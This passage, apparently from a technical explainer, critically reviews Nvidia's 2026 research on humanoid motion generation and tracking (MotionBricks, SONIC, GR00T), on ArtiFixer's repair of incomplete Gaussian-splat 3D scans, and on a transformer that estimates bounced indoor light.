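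MotionBricks makes a new plan ten times a second, or immediately when the command changes. Each plan takes 5 milliseconds, so the regular updates take up only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues avoid replanning more often because MotionBricks shares a small computer with SONIC, which is sensitive to delays. They accept slightly old plans, which are usually harmless, because a late balance correction may do harm.

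### How SONIC follows a plan

SONIC is a tracking controller. Luo and colleagues trained it in simulation on 611 hours of human movement fitted to the G1, using 128 graphics processors for a week. As in the first stage of GPC's training, the controller scored higher when the simulated body stayed closer to the recording. It lost points for jerky commands, exceeding joint limits and touching things with the wrong parts of the body. GPC's later training teaches it to choose its own movements, whereas SONIC always needs instructions from elsewhere.

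One part of SONIC takes ten future poses from the plan, spaced a tenth of a second apart, and compresses them into a short code. Having these poses in advance lets the robot prepare for a jump or a turn. A second part combines the code with the last ten sensor readings, which include joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity, and outputs the joint targets. SONIC doesn't receive the robot's position in the room.

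To prepare SONIC for a real robot, Luo and colleagues varied the friction in the training simulation, moved the body's centre of mass by up to 7.5 or 10 centimetres, depending on the direction, and gave the simulated robot random pushes. They also added errors to the target movements, which should help SONIC handle imperfect output from a generator.

They then compared simulation and reality directly, using the same 124 movements:

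| Measure | Simulated G1 | Real G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Movements completed | 124 of 124 | 123 of 124 |
| Average position error, all measured body parts (mm) | 22.3 | 25.7 |
| Upper body (mm) | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Feet (mm) | 29.0 | 53.7 |

The gap is very small for the upper body but large for the feet, where the error nearly doubles. Arms mostly move through the air, while the movement of the feet depends on friction and exactly how they meet the floor. An error of 5 centimetres may not matter on a flat floor, but it could make a robot miss the edge of a step.

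The completion rate is impressive, but the test was fairly lenient. A movement failed only if the pelvis, a hand or a foot was more than 25 centimetres too high or too low, so the test detects falls better than clumsy movement. The robot tried each movement only once, and with one failure in 124 attempts, the true failure rate for similar movements could plausibly be as high as 4%.

More importantly for MotionBricks, the 99% figure comes from a robot following recordings, so it can't substitute for the missing MotionBricks result. A generator can produce a transition that no person ever performed, which may be harder for SONIC to follow than a recording. Luo and colleagues argue that SONIC also copes with generated movements because they added errors during training, but they don't report a success rate for those movements on the real robot.

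### Where the chain can fail

MotionBricks normally continues from the poses it has already generated, as if the robot had carried them out perfectly. *PredActor* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the generators that receive no feedback from the robot. If somebody pushes the robot, MotionBricks keeps planning the walk as though the push hadn't happened, and SONIC has to bring the robot back to that plan, whereas a person might stop or step aside.

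SONIC can keep a robot balanced through some strong disturbances. In one demonstration, Luo and colleagues dropped an object weighing about 11 kilograms onto the robot from above head height, and it kept its balance. But they warn that the robot may fall during very dynamic movements or under more extreme conditions.

A generator can use feedback from the robot, but this takes some computing power. The planner in *ReactiveBFM* (2026) uses the robot's last 20 frames of actual movement each time it makes a plan. In the G1 experiments, the system ran on a desktop computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, which is far more powerful than the robot's own computer.

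SONIC copies how the body moves relative to itself and doesn't correct the robot's position in the room. If the feet slip a little at every step, the robot can end up short of the target even though each step looks right. MotionBricks' 99.6% success rate in the animation tests is therefore weak evidence that a real robot would reach the same spot. The operator, or another system that measures the robot's position, has to correct the drift.

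The generated motions assume suitable ground, but a real floor may be softer or more slippery. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) tested another tracking controller on a G1 standing on a soft mattress. The robot could squat without falling, but the researchers concluded that stable walking there would need special training. In simulation, SONIC also had trouble with a "zombie crawl" and a cross-legged sitting pose, which both involve prolonged contact with the floor.

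Wang and colleagues don't report how long the robot takes to respond to the joystick, but SONIC's published settings allow a rough estimate. Reading the joystick can take up to 10 milliseconds, generating the movement takes 5, and waiting for SONIC's next update can take another 20. With SONIC's own computing time and the wait for the next motor message, the first changed command should reach the joints within about 40 milliseconds. The blend between plans then lasts 160 milliseconds, so the old plan could influence the robot for about 200 milliseconds after the joystick moves. NVIDIA also offers a separate low-latency version, according to the controller's model card, *GEAR-SONIC*.

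Ye and colleagues train one network to predict future movement and joint commands together, which avoids a handover between two programs. On a Jetson Orin NX, the network produced a command within 20 milliseconds of receiving sensor data, the required limit, in 593 of 600 runs. Timing the whole process is stronger evidence than adding up separate figures for a generator and a tracker, although the robot wasn't moving during the test.

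**Joint limits and collisions.** MotionBricks can generate an arm that passes through the body or a flip that is too dangerous for the hardware. SONIC's training discourages it from exceeding joint limits, but a controller can't faithfully follow a physically impossible motion. As a last resort, if a joint turns too fast, the software stops the movement and makes the joints resist motion like dampers, so the robot gives way gently instead of going limp.

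Wang and colleagues suggest training the generator and the controller together in future. The generator could then learn which movements the robot can perform, and the controller could adapt to the motions the generator tends to produce.

### "Inside the robot's brain"

At Nvidia's press briefing, Rev Lebaredian said MotionBricks can generate motion for a real humanoid "online inside the robot's brain", according to GamesBeat. "Online" means while the robot is moving. If "brain" means the onboard computer, his statement fits the evidence. Ye and colleagues also concluded that both MotionBricks and SONIC ran on the robot, partly because Wang and colleagues discuss the two programs competing for computing power. The exact model of the Orin computer is not public.

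MotionBricks differs from ARDY in this respect. Zhao and colleagues ran their interactive demo on a workstation, and Ye and colleagues say the videos of ARDY with SONIC show a simulated G1.

MotionBricks only plans the robot's movements for the next second or two, although the quote could suggest that it controls the robot by itself. SONIC keeps the robot upright, and a person chooses the direction, speed and style. The robot can't use MotionBricks to find a door or decide to walk through it.

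The demonstration also doesn't show how reliable the system is. A video proves that the robot performed a movement at least once, which is useful evidence that the onboard computer is fast enough. To estimate reliability, researchers have to define success in advance and report every attempt. The MotionBricks paper's only results with "G1" in the name, those for LaFAN1-G1, measure animation generated for a G1-shaped skeleton.

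### Moving around and handling objects

Wang and colleagues showed the G1 walking, running, crouching, moving sideways, sneaking, crawling and moving in more expressive styles. These are all whole-body movements. MotionBricks can also make a character pick up a sword on screen, but that feature relies on exact positions from the game engine, so the robot can't use it. A real robot also has to grip an object firmly enough and notice if it slips.

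Luo and colleagues did test object handling, by connecting SONIC to GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia model that chooses actions from camera images and written instructions. They trained it for these tasks on examples that people had recorded by controlling the robot with virtual-reality equipment. Each attempt counted as either a complete success or a failure:

| Task | Training examples | Attempts | Success |
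|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 300 | 20 | 90% |
| Pick up an object from a table (two objects tested) | 3,900 | 20 per object | 75% and 95% |
| Open a bin by pressing its pedal | 200 | 10 | 70% |
| Pick up a drink can and put it in the bin | 1,000 | 10 | 60% |
| Put a drill in a box and carry the box to a shelf | 300 | 10 | 70% |

These measured success rates are much lower than SONIC's 99% for following recordings. The tests are small, so 60% means six successes in ten attempts. But the difference makes sense, because a robot can walk to the table perfectly and still miss the can.

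These tests didn't use MotionBricks. For the apple task, an earlier generator planned the leg movements. For the others, GR00T produced SONIC's short codes without first generating full poses. When Luo and colleagues made GR00T predict body poses instead, its average success on three of the tasks fell from 68% to 27%, and it never got the can into the bin. Explicit poses are convenient for animators, but they may be a poor way for a model that chooses actions to control a robot.

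*DiPLO* (2026) describes a different system in which a generator plans the movement of both the robot and the object. A G1 picked up, carried and put down an object in all ten attempts at one goal and in five attempts at different goals. In the ten attempts at the same goal, the object ended up an average of 1.8 centimetres from its target. But the system used external motion-capture equipment to track the robot and the object, which removes much of the difficulty of working in an ordinary room. Ten successes in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of only about 70%.

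### Nvidia's robotics releases in November 2026

At the Conference on Robot Learning in November, Nvidia focused on handling objects and introduced GR00T 2, a "world action model" that predicts how a robot's actions will change its surroundings. Docca reports that GR00T 2 completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of those tasks. With one demonstration per task, its average success rate was 71%, and with five it was 95%.

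The last figure is the most encouraging, since the earlier GR00T model needed hundreds of examples for each of its tasks with SONIC. The rates aren't directly comparable because the two sets of tasks are different. "At least once" is also a generous standard, since a robot that succeeds once in twenty attempts would meet it. Docca doesn't give the number of attempts or say how many of the tests used physical robots.

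GR00T 2 doesn't appear to build on the July movement papers. Docca's description of the model doesn't connect it to MotionBricks, ARDY or GPC. Docca says that it builds on Cosmos, Nvidia's family of world models, and that its training data include 100,000 hours of first-person video. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA launches GR00T 2 and Isaac Lab 3.0 at CoRL* (2026) presents it as an update to the GR00T line.

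The same seems to be true of two Nvidia papers that were finalists for the conference's best paper awards. GRAIL generates 3D objects and scenes in which simulated humanoids can practise moving around and handling things. It has a similar purpose to Nvidia's work on virtual worlds, but Docca doesn't name any of the July papers as a component. RoboTTT lets a robot controller use a much longer history of images and actions without slowing down.

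Isaac Lab 3.0, the new version of Nvidia's software for training robots in simulation, has the clearest link to the July papers. Users can now run it with Newton, the physics engine that also includes the solver for snow, sand and elastic solids from those papers. Docca's examples are cables, cloth and a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip. They show that Nvidia wants to simulate soft objects for robot training, but Newton contains several solvers, so the examples may not use the one from July.

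Docca also reports that training a robot hand to handle objects using vision was up to 2.5 times as fast in Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton as in version 2.3 with PhysX, Nvidia's older physics engine. Both the software version and the engine changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup came from Newton.

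## How does ArtiFixer repair an incomplete 3D scan?

ArtiFixer uses a video generator to clean up and complete a 3D scan made from photographs. It takes pictures of the scan along a new camera path, then repairs the damaged parts of each picture and fills in the empty ones. A separate program can then fit a new 3D scene to the results. De Lutio, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report in *ArtiFixer* that its repaired pictures match real photographs clearly better than those from earlier methods. However, any parts missing from the original photographs are guesses, and somebody still has to add solid surfaces to the repaired scene.

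### How blobs become a picture

A Gaussian splat scene consists of soft, partly transparent blobs. Each has a position, a size along three axes, a rotation, an opacity and a colour. The colour can vary with the viewing direction, which helps with shiny surfaces. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which needed one to five million blobs for each scene tested.

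A program fits the blobs to photographs as follows:

1. It finds points that appear in several photographs, and uses them to work out where each camera was. This also gives a sparse cloud of 3D points.
2. It places a blob at each point.
3. It renders the scene from the position of one of the cameras and compares the result with the real photograph.
4. It adjusts the blobs slightly to reduce the difference, then repeats steps 3 and 4 with other photographs.
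5. Every 100 rounds, it copies small blobs where detail is missing, splits blobs that are too large and deletes those that have become almost transparent.

The scene is ready after 30,000 rounds, which took Kerbl and colleagues roughly 30 to 45 minutes. A graphics card can then render it from any position at more than 100 frames a second.

To find the colour C of a pixel, the program goes through the blobs that cover it, from front to back:

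C = α₁c₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂c₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)α₃c₃ + …

Here cᵢ is the colour of blob i, and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel, which decreases towards the blob's edge. Each blob contributes only as much colour as the blobs in front of it let through.

For example, suppose a pixel shows a dark chair in front of a wall, with brightness measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The chair's blob has α = 0.8 and brightness 0.2, and the wall's has α = 0.9 and brightness 0.6. The pixel's brightness is 0.8 · 0.2 + (1 − 0.8) · 0.9 · 0.6, or about 0.27. A faint white speck in front of the chair, with α = 0.3 and brightness 1, contributes 0.3 and dims everything behind it by 30%. The pixel's brightness rises to about 0.49, which makes the chair look washed out.

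### Why new angles look worse

The fitting program checks the scene only from where the cameras were, and very different arrangements of blobs can look the same from there. A speck 1 centimetre wide, 10 centimetres in front of a camera, covers the same pixels as a 30-centimetre patch of wall 3 metres away. If few other cameras saw that patch, the program may produce the speck instead of the wall, and a viewer who steps to the side will see a speck floating in mid-air and a hole in the wall.

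Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Difix3D+* as the shape-radiance ambiguity, meaning that a scene can reproduce every photograph perfectly and still have the wrong shape. Holes also appear in areas that no camera captured, because nothing in the fitting process puts blobs there. Blur appears where there were too few photographs for the program to detect that a large blob needed splitting.

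Researchers' usual tests missed much of this because they held back every eighth frame of a video, so each test view was very close to one the program had already used. For *Nerfbusters*, Warburg, Weber and colleagues (2023) instead filmed 12 scenes twice with a hand-held phone. They built each scene from one video and tested it against the other, which followed a different path. This is closer to what happens when someone scans a room in 20 seconds and then wants to move around it freely.

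### What ArtiFixer takes in

ArtiFixer starts from an ordinary splat scene, which takes a little under ten minutes to fit. For each frame of the new camera path, it receives:

- the rendered picture, with its specks and holes
- an opacity map, which shows how much of each pixel the blobs cover
- the line of sight through each pixel, so that it can follow the camera even where the picture is empty
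- some of the original photographs, for reference
- optionally, a written description of the scene.

The generator is an adapted version of Wan 2.1, an open text-to-video model with 14 billion parameters. De Lutio and colleagues had to decide how to give it the damaged picture. Some earlier methods start from random noise and supply the picture as extra input. They usually produce the right kind of scene, but may replace a table with a different one. Other methods start from the damaged picture itself, which preserves the table but fails in the holes. Every hole is equally black, so the network lacks the randomness it needs to pick one of the many things that could be there.

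ArtiFixer mixes the two according to opacity:

z_mix = O · z_damaged + (1 − O) · ε

Here z_damaged is the rendered picture in compressed form, ε is random noise, and O is the opacity. For the pixel with the speck, the chair and the wall, O is 1 − 0.7 · 0.2 · 0.1, or 0.986, so the generator starts almost entirely from the rendering. In a hole, O is 0 and the generator starts from pure noise, like an ordinary video generator. Along the edge of a hole, it starts from a blend of the rendering and noise.

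During training, a program also mixes this starting point with the clean picture:

z_t = (1 − t) · z_mix + t · z_clean

The network learns to predict the difference z_clean − z_mix, which points from the damaged picture to the clean one. To repair a picture, it follows that direction in a few steps.

High opacity means that something is present in the scan, but it may be an error. A dense speck has high opacity, so the generator starts from it just as it would from a real object. The generator has to use its training, the reference photographs and the surrounding frames to distinguish the speck from a real object.

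### Keeping the frames consistent

The first version of the generator processes 81 frames together, so each frame can influence all the others. This keeps the frames consistent, but it is slow, and separately generated clips may not match. The researchers therefore used the first version to train a faster one that generates a few frames at a time, basing each group on those before it. It needs four denoising steps and can continue for hundreds of frames.

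To limit the drift common in autoregressive models, de Lutio and colleagues trained the faster version on its own output to teach it to cope with its earlier mistakes. It also receives a new rendering of the scene for every frame, which helps it keep showing the same room. The researchers found this was enough to stop errors from building up, even though they trained it only on short clips.

ArtiFixer then offers three ways to use the result. Plain ArtiFixer shows the generated frames directly. ArtiFixer3D fits the blobs again, treating the generated frames as photographs. ArtiFixer3D+ renders this new scene and runs the generator over it once more. Refitting makes the frames consistent, because they are all rendered from the same blobs. But where the generated frames differ slightly, the blobs can't match all of them exactly, so ArtiFixer3D's output is a little blurrier.

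A test of consistency supports this explanation. It uses estimated depth to project one view onto another and measures how much they differ, so lower is better:

| Method | Difference between views |
|---|---|
| Difix3D+ | 0.0974 |
| GenFusion | 0.0817 |
| Gen3C | 0.0766 |
| ArtiFixer | 0.0749 |
| ArtiFixer3D+ | 0.0697 |
| ArtiFixer3D | 0.0646 |

The generator alone is only about 2% better than Gen3C, an earlier Nvidia video model, so most of the improvement comes from refitting the scene.

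Wu and colleagues' Difix3D+, also from Nvidia, refits the scene too, but it has to work in stages because its generator repairs each picture separately, which makes the results flicker from frame to frame. At each stage, it moves the camera a short way from the original photographs, repairs the new views, adds them to the training images and refits the scene for 1,500 rounds before moving the camera again. ArtiFixer can generate all the views in one pass and refit afterwards.

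### How the researchers made damaged examples

The generator learns repair from pairs of damaged and clean pictures of the same view. De Lutio and colleagues made these pairs from DL3DV-10K, a large collection of videos of real places. For each place, they found the two camera positions that differed most in location and direction, and sorted the other cameras into two groups around them. From each group, they chose 2 to 12 widely spaced cameras and built a splat scene from those photographs alone. They then rendered the scene from the position of an unused camera to get the damaged picture, and used that camera's real photograph as the clean one.

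This produces realistic damage because specks and holes arise the same way they do in a user's scan. The researchers also blanked out the end of some videos completely, including the opacity map, so the generator had to reconstruct those frames from the reference photographs, the description and the camera's movement.

Training ArtiFixer took about 15,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, slightly more than training MotionBricks. Wu and colleagues adapted their smaller image model in a few hours on one consumer graphics card.

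### Repairing what the cameras saw badly

The researchers used four measures of image quality:

- **PSNR** compares pictures pixel by pixel and expresses the average squared error in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, a typical pixel is off by about 10% of the full brightness range. Three more decibels halve the squared error.
- **SSIM** compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches. Identical pictures score 1.
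- **LPIPS** compares the features that a neural network extracts from two pictures. Lower is better.
- **FID** compares generated and real pictures as groups, as in the motion tests. Lower is better.

The main repair test used the 12 Nerfbusters scenes and 28 DL3DV scenes, with test views well away from the original cameras. "Splats only" is Kerbl and colleagues' method without any repair:

| Scenes | Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
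|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerfbusters | Splats only | 17.66 | 0.678 | 0.327 | 113.8 |
| | Difix3D+ | 18.51 | 0.686 | 0.264 | 41.8 |
| | ArtiFixer | 19.83 | 0.701 | 0.254 | 37.8 |
| | ArtiFixer3D | 20.24 | 0.729 | 0.267 | 39.7 |
| | ArtiFixer3D+ | 20.12 | 0.713 | 0.264 | 41.2 |
| DL3DV | Splats only | 17.18 | 0.588 | 0.384 | 107.2 |
| | Difix3D+ | 17.99 | 0.602 | 0.293 | 40.9 |
| | ArtiFixer | 19.73 | 0.672 | 0.231 | 20.9 |
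| | ArtiFixer3D | 20.14 | 0.705 | 0.256 | 24.3 |
| | ArtiFixer3D+ | 20.06 | 0.686 | 0.242 | 22.6 |

ArtiFixer3D improves on Difix3D+ by 1.7 dB on Nerfbusters, or roughly a third less squared error, and by 2.2 dB on DL3DV, or 40% less. The paper's claim that all three versions beat every rival by a substantial margin is too strong for Nerfbusters, where Difix3D+ has a slightly better LPIPS than ArtiFixer3D and nearly the same FID as ArtiFixer3D+.

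The Nerfbusters result is probably the better guide to how ArtiFixer would handle an unfamiliar scan, because ArtiFixer's training scenes came from the DL3DV collection.

On Mip-NeRF 360, another standard set of scenes, the researchers built each scene from three, six or nine photographs. With three, ArtiFixer3D+ reached 17.5 dB, compared with 16.6 for CAT3D, the best competing method, and 13.1 for splats only. It also scored higher than splats fitted to nine photographs, which reached 16.8. Taking more photographs is still much better than repairing a bad scan. Kerbl and colleagues reached 27.2 dB on scenes from the same collection with a full set of photographs, although their test views were closer to the original cameras.

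### Inventing what no camera saw

For a second test, the researchers built scenes from DL3DV in the same way as their damaged training examples, leaving large areas that no chosen camera had seen:

| Method | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splats without repair | 16.12 | 0.537 | 0.445 | 92.9 |
| Fixer | 13.93 | 0.443 | 0.535 | 79.4 |
| Gen3C | 15.50 | 0.491 | 0.476 | 68.4 |
| Difix3D+ | 16.34 | 0.564 | 0.382 | 21.8 |
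| GenFusion | 17.03 | 0.624 | 0.392 | 132.9 |
| ArtiFixer | 19.75 | 0.643 | 0.303 | 12.2 |
| ArtiFixer3D | 19.92 | 0.673 | 0.306 | 16.3 |
| ArtiFixer3D+ | 20.15 | 0.662 | 0.307 | 13.9 |

Older methods tended to score well on one kind of measure and badly on another. GenFusion fills holes with blur, which keeps pixel error moderate but looks unrealistic. Difix3D+ produces sharper pictures that are hardly more accurate than the unrepaired scan. Fixer, which Nvidia includes in its software for reconstructing real places, had a lower PSNR (a measure of pixel accuracy) than the unrepaired scan. Nvidia's *How to Enhance 3D Gaussian Reconstruction Quality for Simulation* presents Fixer as a tool for removing blur, holes and false geometry, but Fixer can't generate much in a large empty area. ArtiFixer did best on all four measures, and ArtiFixer3D+ had about half GenFusion's squared error.

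The generator's size explains only part of this. A version of ArtiFixer3D+ with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GenFusion's 1.4 billion, still scored 19.0 dB.

These scores average over whole pictures, though, so they mix repaired areas with invented ones. The researchers don't report separately how closely the invented areas matched the real place. Warburg and colleagues excluded such areas from their scores because most methods at the time weren't designed to fill them in.

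The measures are also inherently poor at judging invented content. If a hidden corner contains a bookcase and the generator draws a convincing cupboard, the cupboard may get a worse PSNR score than a brown smear would. It may still get a good FID score, since FID only measures how closely the pictures as a group resemble real ones. *HalluGen* (2025), a study of errors in image restoration, found that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS often give good scores to pictures with invented content. ArtiFixer's results are therefore good evidence that it fills holes plausibly, but weak evidence that it fills them correctly.

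### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers trained several versions on a shorter schedule and tested them on Mip-NeRF 360:

| Version | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from noise, with the rendering as extra input | 14.52 | 87.6 |
| Starts from the rendering, without opacity mixing | 17.34 | 87.1 |
| Full method, without the preparatory training of the fast version | 17.58 | 74.9 |
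| Full method | 17.99 | 69.4 |

Starting from the rendering improves accuracy the most, by 2.8 dB. Opacity mixing adds another 0.65 dB and accounts for most of the improvement in FID, which fits its purpose of making empty areas look real. The written description added only 0.14 dB with three photographs and almost nothing with nine.

### Speed and known limits

The main version generates 8.4 frames a second on a GB300, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, which is about 70 times as fast as the original Wan model. Using one denoising step instead of four makes the main version more than three times as fast, but the empty areas become less sharp and less stable. The smaller version generates 34 frames a second. ArtiFixer3D renders 268 frames a second, because once the scene is refitted, the computer only has to draw blobs.

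De Lutio and colleagues acknowledge that the generator is much slower than drawing a splat scene directly. It also produces frames in groups, which adds a delay that could be a problem for robots. The two versions that show generated frames are limited to 720p. Fine details sometimes come out blurred, and so does writing, which could matter for a robot that has to read labels or signs. Colours can also shift slightly where the rendering is missing or badly damaged. The researchers also warn that people could use convincing invented scenery to deceive others, and they suggest watermarks.

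### When a plausible wall is not the real wall

AEC Magazine reports that Nvidia expects people to use ArtiFixer for architecture, city planning and preparing environments for training and testing robots. Invented content is a bigger problem for some of these uses than others. A robot learning to walk through rooms in general needs many believable rooms, and it makes little difference whether a particular wall exists. But if a company is testing whether its robot can get from the loading bay to the lift in a specific building, an invented wall could block a real doorway. An invented gap could be worse, because the robot would pass the test and then fail in the building.

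*HorizonNav* (2026), a study of robot navigation, shows how this can happen with a different video generator. The researchers generated views of what might lie ahead and tried to build 3D maps from them. They got a usable map in 58 of 67 cases, but 22 of those maps had no workable route for the robot. In some of these, false or swollen geometry had closed a narrow passage. Longer videos sometimes helped by adding viewpoints, but sometimes made things worse because nonexistent objects spread into the robot's path. The study didn't test ArtiFixer, whose error rate could be very different because it has a scan to guide it.

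A repair model can also alter areas that a camera saw clearly. Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan (2026), in *FixAnything*, built a similar repair model on another version of Wan 2.1. When they didn't mark which frames were already clean, the model removed a wet-floor sign from one of them. Marking the clean frames prevented this. The model also sometimes added a nonexistent tree-like object that changed shape and position from frame to frame. That kind of mistake is relatively easy to detect because the frames don't match. A wall that stays in the same wrong place would pass any consistency test, including the one on which ArtiFixer3D did best.

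Users therefore need to know which parts of a scene are guesses. ArtiFixer doesn't label them in its output, and after refitting, blobs from invented frames look like any others. A developer could keep the original scan's opacity map and mark everything that was empty as unverified. That would flag filled holes, but not solid-looking specks that the generator turned into something else.

Another way to spot invented details is to generate several versions with different random noise. If a corner contains a cupboard in one version and a plant in another, the object is probably invented. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) warns that such uncertainty estimates can be unreliable for unfamiliar inputs and can assign high confidence to invented features. A generator trained on many similar offices may draw the same wrong wall every time. In *ArtifactWorld*, Wang and Shi (2026) train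 a network to map the damage in a splat scene, then use the map to guide the repair. A similar map could also show users what the model is likely to have changed.

### Can a robot bump into it?

A repaired splat scene has no surfaces that a physics engine can use directly. The generator outputs flat pictures, according to the model card, NVIDIA's *ArtiFixer Overview* (2026). ArtiFixer3D turns them into blobs, but each blob fades out gradually, so it has no definite edge where a robot's hand should stop. Physics engines normally need a collision mesh, a surface made of triangles that marks where solid objects begin.

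An NVIDIA tutorial for the company's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, shows the difference using a splat model of a kitchen made with another company's generator. A test cube rests on the simulator's flat floor but passes through the kitchen's blobs. The user then imports a separate collision mesh, lines it up with the blobs and makes it invisible. The robot's camera now records the blobs, while its wheels and body touch the mesh. The scale also has to be right, so the user compares the kitchen by eye with a cube one metre wide and doubles the size of the room.

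The two parts can easily fail to match. In *Loading .usdz files from Nurec pipeline into Isaac Sim does not load mesh file*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, samahithsa described a collision mesh that was nearly 100 times smaller than the blobs and misaligned with them. An error that large is obvious, but if the mesh is only a few centimetres off, a robot can collide with a table that looks out of reach on its camera.

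A developer could build a collision mesh from ArtiFixer's repaired views, but any invented wall would also be solid, and the real walls might be slightly out of place. Warburg and colleagues measured errors in depth, surface direction and colour, whereas de Lutio and colleagues measured only how the images looked and how consistent they were with each other.

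## How do the rendering papers compute light and materials?

Nvidia's rendering papers cover different parts of computing each pixel's brightness and colour. One trains a network to estimate the light that has bounced around a room. Another reduces noise in conventional path tracing when objects move, and VideoNeuMat uses a video generator to create materials for 3D surfaces. The lighting network is promising but too slow for games. Nvidia says it works "without tracing a single ray", but that is true of only part of the process.

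### The rendering equation

All of this work goes back to the rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986. The light leaving a point on a surface is the light the surface emits plus the incoming light that it reflects towards the viewer:

L(x, ωₒ) = Lₑ(x, ωₒ) + ∫ f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) · Lᵢ(x, ωᵢ) · (n · ωᵢ) dωᵢ

Here x is the point and ωₒ is the direction towards the viewer. Lₑ is the light emitted at x, which is zero except on light sources such as lamps. The integral adds up the reflected light from every direction ωᵢ above the surface. Lᵢ is the light arriving from that direction, and f is how strongly the material reflects it towards ωₒ. The last factor depends on the angle between the incoming light and n, the direction the surface faces. Light arriving at a shallow angle to the surface spreads over a larger area, so it contributes less.

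The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving from a wall is the light leaving that wall, which depends in turn on the light arriving there. If e is the light from the lamps and T stands for one bounce off all the surfaces in the scene, the total is

e + Te + T²e + T³e + …

Suppose every surface in a closed room reflects half the light that hits it. If the lamps deliver 1 unit of light to the walls directly, the first bounce adds 0.5, the next 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. A renderer that ignored bounced light would therefore make the room half as bright as it should be.

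Path tracing estimates the sum by following random paths backwards from the camera. For each pixel, the program sends a ray into the scene and finds the first surface it hits. It then picks a random new direction, follows the ray to the next surface, and repeats this until the path reaches a light or the program stops it. The average over many paths approaches the correct answer, but halving the noise takes four times as many paths.

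### Is the lighting method part of ArtiFixer?

The lighting method has its own conference paper, *A Generalizable Light Transport 3D Embedding for Global Illumination* (Xu, Varma T and colleagues, 2026), so it is separate from ArtiFixer, despite the wording of Nvidia's post. Eight researchers from Nvidia and the University of California, San Diego, wrote the paper and released a preprint in October 2025.

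The two methods also can't be combined directly. The colours in ArtiFixer's scenes include the light in the room when it was photographed, but the lighting method needs the surfaces' own colours and the positions of the lamps as separate inputs. A developer would have to work these out before using the lighting method on a repaired scan.

### What the network computes

The network predicts only bounced light, which the researchers call global illumination. A renderer has to calculate the light coming straight from the lamps separately and add it. This is easier because it takes only one step from each visible point to each lamp.

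For matte surfaces, the network can make a further simplification. Such a surface reflects light equally in all directions, so the renderer only needs the total incoming light, called irradiance:

reflected light = (surface colour / π) · irradiance

The network therefore predicts one irradiance value per colour channel at each point, whatever the position of the camera.

In the first of the method's two stages, a program scatters about 20,000 points over the surfaces of the scene. Each point has a position, a direction, a surface colour and a brightness, which is above zero only on lamps. A transformer processes these points and gives about half of them a latent code. Comparing every point with every other would take 400 million comparisons per layer, so the transformer compares points only within groups of up to 1,024. This takes about 10 million comparisons after the reduction to 10,000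 points.

In the second stage, the program finds the 32 codes closest to each visible point in the picture. A smaller network weighs them by the point's position, direction and colour, and outputs the irradiance. Nearby codes are enough because the transformer has already included the effects of distant surfaces in them.

The researchers chose a transformer because its layers resemble bounces of light. In each layer, a point gathers information from other points, much as a surface gathers light from other surfaces, and a stack of layers can pass that information on several times. In a hallway scene in the preprint by Xu, Varma T and colleagues (2025), the points that most influenced a spot the lamp couldn't reach directly were mostly on the hallway's other walls, not on the lamp. The researchers present the resemblance as a guide to the design, not a mathematical equivalence.

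### Training without a camera

Xu and colleagues generated 13,900 indoor scenes with varied floor plans, furniture and textures, and put rectangular lights in the ceilings. In each scene, a conventional path tracer calculated the correct irradiance at 2 million points, using 1,024 rays per point and following each for up to five steps. Preparing the dataset took roughly 250 days of processor time, and training the network took about five days on four Nvidia A10 processors.

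The points lay on all the surfaces, including those a particular camera wouldn't see. This helps the lighting stay consistent when the camera moves. Earlier networks that worked from a flat picture had no information about objects outside it, so a red sofa just beyond the edge couldn't tint the wall.

"Without tracing a single ray" accurately describes how the finished network estimates bounced light, but all its training answers came from ray tracing. The program also uses rays to find the visible points in each picture, though a game could do that with ordinary rasterization. The paper says, more carefully, that the network needs no path-traced or rasterized "illumination cues" as input.

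### How accurate is it?

The preprint compares the method with three alternatives on 105 scenes that its network hadn't trained on. One alternative, a network called Deep Shading, predicts light from a 2D image. It did so badly on new scenes that Xu and colleagues trained it on the test scenes. The other network, which Hermosilla and colleagues introduced in 2019, works in 3D but was designed for single objects, so Xu and colleagues enlarged it.

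| Method | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Path tracing, 64 paths per pixel | 0.051 | 0.425 |
| Deep Shading, trained on the test scenes | 0.071 | 0.882 |
| Hermosilla and colleagues' network, enlarged | 0.171 | 0.775 |
| New method | 0.048 | 0.912 |

The new method's squared error is only 6% lower than path tracing's. The difference in SSIM is much larger because SSIM compares patterns in small patches, and grain disrupts those patterns even where the average brightness is right.

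Games normally run a denoiser, a program that smooths out the grain, before showing the picture. The researchers didn't include a denoised path tracer in this comparison, and they don't claim that their network can replace one. The results show that the network clearly beats earlier networks of its kind, but they don't show whether it beats what a game would use today.

A path tracer's errors are random and shrink as it follows more paths, but the network's errors remain however long the program runs. In the researchers' examples, light leaks under a bowl and around the base of a toilet, and strong colours come out too pale. One carpet has a dark edge because some of the scattered points lay underneath it, in complete darkness. The network is also less reliable when the only lamp is in another room and its light comes through a half-open door, a situation that was rare in the training scenes.

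The model handles changes to a scene fairly well. When Xu and colleagues moved a sofa closer to the lamp, the sofa became brighter and a nearby cabinet became darker. When they changed a pale floor to green, the walls picked up a green tint. Neither change required retraining, although each scene in the training data had only one arrangement of lights.

More scattered points would probably improve accuracy. In a small test with 90 training scenes and 10 test scenes, increasing the number from 5,000 to 20,000 raised the PSNR from 28.5 to 34.6 decibels, which cut the squared error by about three quarters. Accuracy was still rising at 20,000, the largest number tested.

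### Half a second per picture

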